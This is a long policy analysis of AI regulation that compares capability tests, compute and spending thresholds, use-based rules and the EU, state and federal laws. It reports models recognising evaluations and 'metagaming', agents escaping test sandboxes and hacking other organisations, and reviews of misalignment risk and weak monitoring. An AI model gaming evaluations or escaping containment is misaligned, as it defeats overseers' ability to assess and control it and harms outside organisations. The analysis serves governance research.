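A test score can differ from what a model is able to do, sometimes by a lot. One reason is the number of attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each puzzle in a set every time it tries, and the attempts are independent:

| Attempts allowed per puzzle | Share of puzzles solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 12 | 72% |
| 16 | 81% |

In practice, OpenAI has scored its puzzles on 12 attempts and its simulated networks on 16, while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports the average for a single attempt. A law that applied to any model able to solve half the puzzles would cover this model under OpenAI's method but not under AISI's. Which method is better depends on the attack. A criminal with a copy of a program at home can try as often as he likes, but someone attacking a bank's live network may set off an alarm on the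 first failed attempt.

A small number of attempts can also make a model look incapable when it isn't. On Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated networks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed all 10. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would still fail all 10 attempts about 35% of the time (0.9^10). To be 95% confident that a model's success rate is below 1%, a tester would need to see about 300 failures in a row. AISI has let models use 100 million tokens in a single attempt at another of these networks. At $10 per million tokens, testing one model with 300 attempts of that length would cost $300,000.

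A capability threshold therefore has to specify what happens when the tests are inconclusive. If the rule applies only to models shown to be dangerous in testing, developers benefit from short and cheap testing. If it applies unless developers can rule the danger out, as OpenAI's August statement about Astra implies, they have a reason to pay for better tests, but the rule will cover some harmless models in the meantime.

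Tests also become less useful as models improve. When Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, many of the tests people used to compare it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, meaning both models scored close to the maximum. Some people concluded that the two were about equally good at hacking, but harder tests that appeared later showed a large gap.

The maximum score on a test can be well below 100%. One of the harder tests, ExploitGym, contains 898 real flaws, but its creators estimate that only 60–70% of them allow the kind of attack the test requires. A law with a threshold of 75% on ExploitGym would never apply to any model. A model that scored 50% would already have completed about three-quarters of the possible tasks.

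A saturated test can still help to clear a weak model, but it can't show how far a strong one exceeds the top of the scale. Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate AI research have saturated, according to a security blog's reading of the company's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found for the evaluator METR that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. AISI has been building increasingly hard hacking tests since 2023, so a statute that named a particular test would probably be out of date before its first review.

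Testers may also have examined a different version of a system from the one people use. Some early comparisons with GPT-5.5 used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger version. Developers also keep adding software around a model after its release. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the model's system card about Dots, always-on agents that run on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate assessment can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that each assessment list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when one of them changes.

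Some models can recognise a test. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that this may be more common, and its models' hidden abilities stronger, than it believes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", where a model reasons about how someone will evaluate it instead of simply doing the task. Such a model could behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests, without an engineer programming it to. Testers can look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but InfoQ reports that this method became substantially less reliable with Astra.

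Nearly all of these problems make a model look weaker than it is. A threshold based on test results will therefore tend to miss dangerous models more often than it covers harmless ones, unless the drafters set it low enough to compensate.

### From the ability to the harm

Even a perfect measurement of a model's ability would not predict how much harm the model will cause. Mythos Preview is a good example because the evidence about what it could do is unusually detailed and Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. Anthropic instead gave it to selected organisations under Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

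Anthropic said the model was a leap forward in finding software flaws and in writing exploits that take advantage of them. An attacker needs both skills. Epoch AI examined the public evidence in June 2026 and reached a different conclusion about each.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos Preview also outperformed earlier models in Anthropic's own experiments, where it could often get a target computer to run any code it supplied, which earlier models rarely managed.

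The evidence on finding flaws looks more dramatic but is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, teams recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so these organisations were also searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The start-up AISLE says even some small downloadable models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

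The results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support that explanation. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems better than the earlier tools. But curl is only one program, and one of the most heavily checked in the world, so the model might do better elsewhere. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model on a par with elite security researchers.

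A lawmaker who wanted to restrict the dangerous part of this ability should probably target exploits rather than finding flaws. If other models can find most of the same flaws, a rule about finding them would avoid only a small share of the harm when someone switched to one of those models. The assault weapons ban was so weak because switching to substitutes likewise avoided little harm. A rule about exploits would avoid a larger share, at least until competitors caught up.

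But an ability to write exploits causes harm only under certain conditions.

In April, an ordinary criminal couldn't use Mythos Preview. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5, which had similar scores on many tests, had been released to the public without a catastrophe. That is reassuring about GPT-5.5, but it is weaker evidence about the stronger version of Mythos Preview, which never was.

The ExploitGym test switches off the standard protections of the software that the model attacks, while ExploitBench leaves them on. A model could therefore score highly on ExploitGym and still have little ability to hurt a well-run company. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, but the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

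The speed of repairs also matters. Suppose criminals used to need 30 days to write an exploit after a flaw became public, and a new model cuts this to one day. A company that installs repairs after 20 days used to be safe and is now exposed for 19 days, while a company that installs them within a day is as safe as before. Epoch AI similarly expects that if models as good as Mythos become widely available, companies would need to fix flaws much faster to avoid an increase in successful attacks.

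**Intent and legitimate use.** Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that the latest models did the equivalent of a year of test attacks on its systems in under three weeks. These tests used the same skill that a criminal would use. Writing exploits also makes it easier to find flaws, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. As a hypothetical example, if an engineer spends two hours checking each report, raising the share of correct reports from 20% to 80% cuts the checking time per real flaw from ten hours to two and a half. Epoch AI thinks fewer false alarms are among the model's main practical advantages.

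A restriction based on ability therefore also hinders defenders. When OpenAI limited access to Astra's most powerful hacking tools, it acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate security work, according to Axios. Selective access, as in Project Glasswing, reduces this problem for the organisations that get in, but a small hospital with old software is unlikely to be one of them.

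### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A capability threshold gives a developer a reason to test its own models badly, or at least to interpret unclear results generously. Brundage and colleagues argue that outside auditors should therefore check the developer's claims, using non-public information. They describe four levels of assurance. The first is the best that the industry does now. The top two are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest.

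Anthropic's August report was an early test of outside review. It covers the company's models as of mid-July 2026, including unreleased ones, and concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend. METR examined this conclusion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers based their work only on the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions at its request.

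The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they largely rejected its reasons. Anthropic had argued that its models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm. The reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples in the internal version also made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

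The reasons matter because they determine how long the conclusion will last. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance of being inclined to, and a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards. If these are independent, the risk is

0.01 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02%

If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to cause the harm, and nothing else changes, the risk rises fiftyfold to 1%. A regulator who had been told only that the risk was "low" would have no warning of this. A regulator who knew the risk was low because the current model probably lacked the capability would test each new model before assuming the risk was still low.

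METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, reached a similar verdict on a different threshold, which serves as an early warning that AI is speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July.

Putting a number on this ability didn't settle the question. In the public version of its report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, and it considered a figure above 2 plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators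 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. If the true uncertainty were 10% in either direction, the factor could be anything from about 1.8 to 2.2. "Below 2" would then accurately describe the central estimate but be a poor basis for deciding whether to take precautions.

Outsiders can't check this themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and it arises less with training compute, because a developer can report a total without explaining how it gets good results. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have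 settled the question.

The last of the five steps can fail even when nobody disputes the threshold. The security blog reports that Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in the automated filters meant to stop its models from helping with known chemical and biological weapons. The company raised its estimate of that risk for the earlier period. When a rule requires safeguards above a capability threshold, somebody also has to check that they are switched on.

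### The EU's test of high-impact capabilities

The EU's AI Act puts a capability threshold into law. It classes a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk", and gives its developer extra duties, if the model has "high-impact capabilities". The act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model above the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 operations is presumed to have them, but the legal test is the capabilities themselves.

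A developer whose model is above the compute threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, even if it plans to argue that the model is an exception, as Meta could for Llama 3.1 405B today. A model below the threshold can also have high-impact capabilities, and DeepSeek's R1 would have been a strong candidate if these rules had applied in January 2025.

However, a developer below the threshold has little reason to volunteer, and the act sets no test or score that would require it to. The Commission can decide the matter itself, based on evidence such as test results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. It may also consider how many people use the model, and it presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use it. The number of users measures access rather than ability, so this route covers part of what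 a pure capability threshold leaves out.

Because the definition is relative, it keeps up with progress without amendment, as the most advanced models of 2028 will set the standard in 2028. But it isn't tied to any level of danger, so it would cover the best models even if they were harmless. If models learned to give real help with a biological weapon in 2026, a model with the same ability in 2028 might be well behind the leaders and no longer meet the definition, though it would help a terrorist just as much. The compute presumption partly fills that gap, because it doesn't change as the leading models improve. It would still cover the older model if the developer had used more than 10^25 operations and the Commission had not accepted that the model was an exception.

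Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that the Commission can also add benchmarks and change the compute figure without a full vote in Parliament. A benchmark would make the capability test easier to apply, but it would become less useful over time, like the others.

### Dangers that are not on the list

A capability threshold is closer to the danger than any other marker that can apply before anyone is hurt. It also lets a regulator match the precaution to the problem. A model that is good at hacking but poor at biology can get stronger protection against hackers without facing other restrictions. A compute threshold doesn't show which safeguards a model needs.

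Al Ramiah and colleagues nevertheless argue against using capability tests as the main trigger. They want governments to be able to halt the training of very powerful models worldwide. They compare AI with aviation, where engineers can calculate risks from a long record of known failures. AI has no such record. Tests for dangerous capabilities cover only the failures somebody has thought of, so they can't rule out others. Compute is a cruder measure, but a limit on it applies whatever the danger turns out to be.

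They are right that a list can include only the dangers its writers think of. Anthropic's August report assesses four kinds of threat, and a model with a fifth dangerous ability would cross none of the thresholds. The drafters of the 1934 machine gun law likewise did not foresee bump stocks. In the same report, Anthropic acknowledges that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, which would leave little time to add a new test.

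A compute threshold also has an advantage in timing if the aim is to stop a model from being trained. Developers can test unfinished versions, as they did with Mythos Preview, and stop if the results are alarming, but by then they have already built a model with the alarming ability. Timing matters much less for decisions about release.

The argument is weaker against using capability tests for those later decisions. Al Ramiah and colleagues themselves would use a broad set of tests to adjust the compute limit. If a model matched the performance of earlier ones using less compute, officials would lower the limit, with a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. General tests suit this purpose better than tests for a list of specific dangers, since an unexpected ability is more likely to come with a broad improvement than to appear alone. That is a guess about how models develop,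 and a specialised biology model would be an exception.

A compute threshold that only decides which models a developer must test also gives less protection against unknown dangers than it seems to. A developer that tests a model for four dangers learns little about a fifth, whatever triggered the tests. The protection has to come from duties that don't require anyone to name the danger first, such as guarding the model against theft, releasing it to a few users before everyone else, and reporting unexpected incidents.

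## Attaching duties to companies, uses and risks

Protecting models from theft and reporting unexpected incidents are jobs for a whole company, whichever model is involved. The policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan therefore argued in a report for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that rules on frontier AI should apply to companies. Others would base the rules on what AI is used for. Most laws passed so far combine several of these criteria, and the combinations also have gaps.

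### Rules for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based rules, which would apply to companies according to something like their spending on AI research and development. One alternative is to base rules on a model's properties, such as its training compute, but this has the weaknesses already described. Another is to base rules on uses, which is meant to protect innovation by leaving developers alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan think use-based rules can be just as onerous, and often much more so, because they burden everyone who puts AI to work.

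Duties attached to a company can cover everything it does, including how it guards its models and how its own staff use unreleased ones. A threshold based on research spending is also harder to avoid than one based on training compute. A developer can stop a training run just below a compute threshold and lose very little, but a company that cuts its research budget by a billion dollars will probably fall behind its competitors.

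Company spending also includes work that the cost of a single training run leaves out. DeepSeek's technical report estimated that training V3 cost about $5.6 million in rented chip time, excluding earlier research and experiments. A law based on the cost of each run would have treated V3 as a cheap project, although DeepSeek needed years of work and thousands of chips to develop it.

Bank regulation has long worked this way, and it shows how a size threshold can fail. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which a US bank automatically faces the Federal Reserve's stricter rules from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion at the end of 2022 and collapsed the following March. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that lighter rules for banks of that size had contributed to weak supervision. Size was a reasonable marker of danger, but Congress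 had set the threshold too high to cover a bank that was big enough to start a panic.

### Revenue and spending tests

New York and Illinois follow California in reserving their heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, adds a spending test. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines a "large" developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years, and raises those thresholds to $5 billion and $10 billion for a "very large" one. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, said that tying coverage to research spending would spare start-ups.

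None of these is a purely entity-based rule, because a company must also have trained, or started training, a model above the compute threshold. The table uses five imaginary companies to show what difference that condition makes. The last column applies only a spending test of $1 billion over three years.

| Company | Yearly revenue | AI spending over three years | Largest training run | SB 53's full duties | FRONTIER Act's "large" tier | Spending test alone |
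|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company | $20 billion | $30 billion | 5 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Research lab with no product | None | $6 billion | 3 × 10^26 | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Efficient developer | $2 billion | $4 billion | 8 × 10^25 | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Start-up that releases its model for download | $30 million | $80 million | 5 × 10^24 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
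| Carmaker working on self-driving | $100 billion | $3 billion | 10^25 | Missed | Missed | Covered |

The strangest omission is the research lab, which has spent $6 billion and trained one of the world's largest models but owes only the basic duties because it sells nothing. One real example of such a lab is Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, which announced that it would sell nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence. The October 2022 chip rule had the same weakness, since a company could escape it by failing to meet either of two conditions. Lawmakers could fix this by applying the further duties to companies with high revenue *or* high spending.

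A spending test alone would cover the lab, but it would also cover the carmaker, whose software poses little risk of helping anyone build a weapon. The drafters would have to say which AI spending counts, and that would bring back some of the difficulty of defining a frontier model.

No size test covers the start-up, though its model may be as dangerous as last year's best if it is as good. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier model in an emergency. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but not someone who downloaded the model a year earlier and runs it alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is therefore best suited to dangers that appear first at the richest companies, and does much less about dangers that arrive later, when the same abilities have become cheap.

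A company can't avoid the bill's duties simply by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries, because the bill adds up the figures for all its affiliates.

### Rules for uses

The EU's AI Act is the best-known use-based law, although it also has the rules for general-purpose models described earlier. It bans some uses outright, including scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime, building face databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet, and reading employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons.

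The act allows a longer list of "high-risk" uses, subject to conditions. A system is usually high-risk if it helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a school place, a welfare payment or asylum, or if it helps run critical infrastructure or assists the police or the courts. AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices can also count. The company that supplies a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep records and ensure a person can oversee it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, most of which were due to start in August 2026.

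Human rights groups tend to favour rules of this kind because they start from the person who is harmed. Their strongest example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. For years the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay large sums, which drove families into debt. It used a risk-scoring program to choose some of the claims it investigated. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that one of the program's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

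A threshold in compute, capability or company spending would never have covered that program, because it was simple software run by a government office. The AI Act covers such a program because it lists decisions about welfare benefits, including decisions to reclaim them. Many public bodies must also assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it.

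But this marker can also miss risky systems. A listed system escapes the high-risk rules if its supplier concludes that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. More than a hundred civil society groups objected to this exception in 2023 because the supplier makes the first judgment about its own product. The act excludes systems that profile individuals from the exception, so the supplier of a program like the Dutch one could not use it.

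Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models, and that developers shouldn't have to manage it alone. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, considers regulating the domestic uses of AI broadly feasible and notes that governments already do it, but he thinks the global competition to build more capable systems limits what traditional regulation can achieve. Both arguments are convincing for banks and hospitals, whose regulators know the business. A bank regulator, for example, can ask why a program turned down a loan without knowing how many operations went into training it.

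### Uses that nobody declares

A use-based rule depends on someone stating what the system is for. The AI Act mostly goes by the purpose the supplier states in its instructions and advertising. If an employer starts using a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the act gives the employer the supplier's duties. This works reasonably well for an employer, because regulators can find it and check its record of whom it hired.

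Regulating by use does not work for a criminal. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with breaking into a hospital's network won't register that purpose, and the act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include it. The law already bans the break-in, whatever tool the offender uses, but that ban is an outcome-based rule, which works poorly when the offender is abroad, anonymous or willing to die.

An accident may involve no use in the ordinary sense. The Hugging Face breach happened in July 2026 after OpenAI agents escaped from their sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, according to LawAI (2026). OpenAI was not using the agents for hiring, lending or any other purpose on a regulator's list. Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also disclosed serious containment failures within a few weeks of the breach.

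Use-based rules and rules for frontier developers therefore address different risks. The Dutch parents needed use-based rules, Hugging Face needed rules for frontier developers, and the other kind would not have helped in either case.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by its possible outcome, and the other American laws have mostly copied the definition. New York's version has changed the most. As passed by the legislature in June 2025, the RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to a second Carnegie Endowment article (2025). *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's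 law. The threshold is now more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the ban on risky releases has been removed.

| Law or bill | Who has the fullest duties | Catastrophic risk | What they must report | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Critical safety incidents within 15 days | Nobody |
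| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same | Same | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Closely follows California and New York | Critical safety incidents, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | "Very large" developers | Same figures as California | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with outside assessments at least every six months | The Commerce Secretary |

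The definition requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but sets no minimum probability for the harm. One developer might treat a 1% chance of 60 deaths as material, while another might ignore any chance below 10%.

The phrase "single incident" narrows the definition more than the numbers do. Suppose criminals use a model to commit 1,000 separate frauds of $5 million each. The total loss is $5 billion, but no single fraud comes near $1 billion, so the developer could plausibly say that the model poses no catastrophic risk. The same goes for a chatbot that contributes to hundreds of suicides in different places. The FRONTIER Act also excludes losses in share value, so a model that caused a stock market crash and no other damage would not qualify.

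These omissions are partly deliberate, since lawmakers wanted to keep a law about disasters separate from laws on fraud and child safety. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered, such as transparency about catastrophic risk. States would still have been free to protect children and regulate how people use AI.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) gives a similar rationale for SB 53. Legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait, so the law requires companies to produce the evidence that later rules will need.

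That is sensible as long as somebody checks the evidence. Illinois is the first state to require such checks, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, large developers must pay an independent auditor to examine their compliance each year. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

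A developer with a weak plan can still pass a compliance audit, though, as long as it follows the plan. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have a similar audit, and very large ones to hire a licensed verifier that also judges whether the plan is good enough. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this to writing technical standards into the statute, because verifiers can change their methods as models change.

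The bill's test of "good enough" is surprisingly permissive. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is worth $20 billion to its users and has a 0.01% chance of killing a million people. At the value of $9.3 million per life that Ito and Sallee used for cars, the expected loss is

0.0001 × 1,000,000 × $9.3 million = $930 million

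The benefits are more than twenty times as large, so the model passes. Many people would accept that ratio for a risk they had chosen themselves, but fewer would let a company take the risk on behalf of a million strangers. A verifier could give extra weight to very large disasters, but the bill doesn't require it to.

### Which incidents a developer must report

The Hugging Face breach is a good test of the reporting duties because it was serious but killed nobody. Under California's SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model, or the theft of one, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law could therefore require a report on such a breach only on other grounds, for example if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

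The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same list but drops the injury requirement. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm. Its author, who is not a lawyer, reads the bill as requiring a report within 72 hours whenever a model breaks out of its test environment. That seems the most natural reading, but the bill never defines "loss of control", so a company could argue that it kept control of an agent it shut down after ten minutes.

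Removing the few words about injury thus lets a regulator learn of escapes before anyone is hurt. The regulator will also receive more reports, many of them about trivial escapes, but this is probably worthwhile because harmless escapes can show how a harmful one might happen. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason.

A reporting rule doesn't keep an agent in its sandbox, however. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add containment rules to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A containment rule would act earlier than a reporting rule, but somebody would have to define adequate containment, and the companies whose containment failed in 2026 presumably thought it was adequate.

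### The EU's exemption for research

European law has a wider gap here. The AI Act does not apply to "research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before a company puts it on the market or into service. The exemption exists because a university laboratory shouldn't need a compliance department to try out an idea, and because an unreleased model normally can't hurt the public.

AI agents have weakened that second assumption. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems, and by mid-October 2026 the European Commission had reportedly asked the two companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers think the exemption puts this testing outside the act, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). Reuters (December 2026),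 citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission nevertheless plans to open formal investigations, perhaps in December.

The Commission has two arguments from the text, but either could fail. One is that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that attacks a real company is operating in the real world. But the act defines such testing as something a company does to gather data about a system's intended purpose, and that definition fits an escape poorly.

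The better argument comes from the duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, who must assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release or use. If the agents ran on a model that was already on the market, the Commission could say that the company's duties had begun and that its own testing was one of the risks to manage. This argument is harder to make for an unreleased model, because the act defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market. The developer could say that it was not yet the provider.

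This exemption depends on whether a system has been released, which used to be a fairly good sign of whether people were exposed to harm. That changed when companies began giving unreleased agents the tools and network access to do real work. Other laws still apply, but criminal laws on hacking generally require intent, which is difficult to show when a company was trying to contain its agent, and people can claim damages only after a break-in.

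The EU could keep the exemption for nearly all researchers by making it depend on isolation. A laboratory whose model can't reach anyone else's computers would stay exempt, while one whose agents can reach the internet would have to contain them properly and report escapes. SB 53 already avoids the problem by including a model's development and internal use in its definition of catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, so they must at least consider that an accident could happen before release.

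### Who can stop a model, and on what proof

The three state laws rely on publicity and fines. If a California developer announced that its new model had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, SB 53 would let the state punish it for breaking its own safety plan, but would give no official the power to stop the release.

The federal government has been stopping releases anyway. In July, Londoño (2026) criticised it in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* for using export controls to keep AI models shut down for weeks over safety concerns, and thought this might be worse than licensing models as the government licenses medicines. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases without specifying its criteria. Companies then don't know what would satisfy officials, and the public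 can't tell whether officials are blocking models because they are dangerous or because of grievances against their developers.

The FRONTIER Act would replace this with a written procedure. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. The timetable would run like this:

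| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order ends unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 ends unless the Secretary makes a new finding |

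At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase. US government contracting officials use the same standard to suspend suppliers, and there it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. A court might read the bill the same way. The Secretary also needs to show only a risk of disaster, which is easier than showing that one will probably happen.

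Except on constitutional claims, no court could review the order until it became final, and a judge could then overturn it only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Ignoring an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also extend to models later trained in substantial part on the suspended model's answers, which would partly close the gap that distillation leaves in compute thresholds.

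In return, companies would get some protection from improvised bans. The procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the July bill still left the first decision about releasing a dangerous model to its developer, which profits from releasing it. That is true, but the developer's decision need not be final if the Secretary is watching.

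Anthropic's own draft bill, a confidential document that Politico published in October 2026, would have required more of the government. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026), officials could have blocked a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the organisations that evaluate models would not have needed a licence. Safety campaigners called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was imprecise and promised to rewrite.

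Whether officials should act first or go to court first depends on how often their alarms are right. Suppose a suspended model would have earned its developer $30 million a day. A mistaken order that lasts 45 days costs 45 × $30 million = $1.35 billion. Suppose also that if the model really is dangerous, the delay while a judge hears the case carries a 5% chance of a $100 billion disaster, an average loss of $5 billion. If *p* is the share of alarms that are genuine, acting first is better when

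*p* × $5 billion > (1 − *p*) × $1.35 billion

which means when *p* is more than about 21%. If the possible disaster is ten times as large, acting first is better even when fewer than 3% of alarms are genuine. This assumes that a court would catch every false alarm, and that officials are trying to prevent disasters rather than punish a company they dislike. Anyone who doubts the second assumption has a good reason to want a judge involved early.

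Congress has since moved towards stronger powers. Lori Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act in November. It would set a minimum for the states and add a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that trains its own more powerful successors, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In early December it had two rivals, a draft of the SAFE AI Act and Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

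The MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring approval before a company can release an advanced model. Under a licensing law like this, a model whose dangers nobody understands stays off the market until its developer has shown enough to get approval, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets it stay on the market until the Secretary has grounds to act. Because the tests in the previous section were so often inconclusive, this difference may matter more than the exact standard of proof.

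California may regulate AI before Congress does. On 18 November Governor Newsom proposed giving the state emergency shutdown powers, baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature on the plan from January. One state's rules can have a wide effect because companies often find it simpler to meet the strictest standard everywhere than to run a different system for each market. The GW Regulatory Studies Center compares this to the way many companies adopted the EU's data protection rules worldwide.

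### Making the targets harder to hurt

Every rule so far depends on identifying which companies, models or uses are dangerous, and each one misses some. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for governments to put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They consider it the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly, and think the speed of that adaptation will set the pace of AI's effects.

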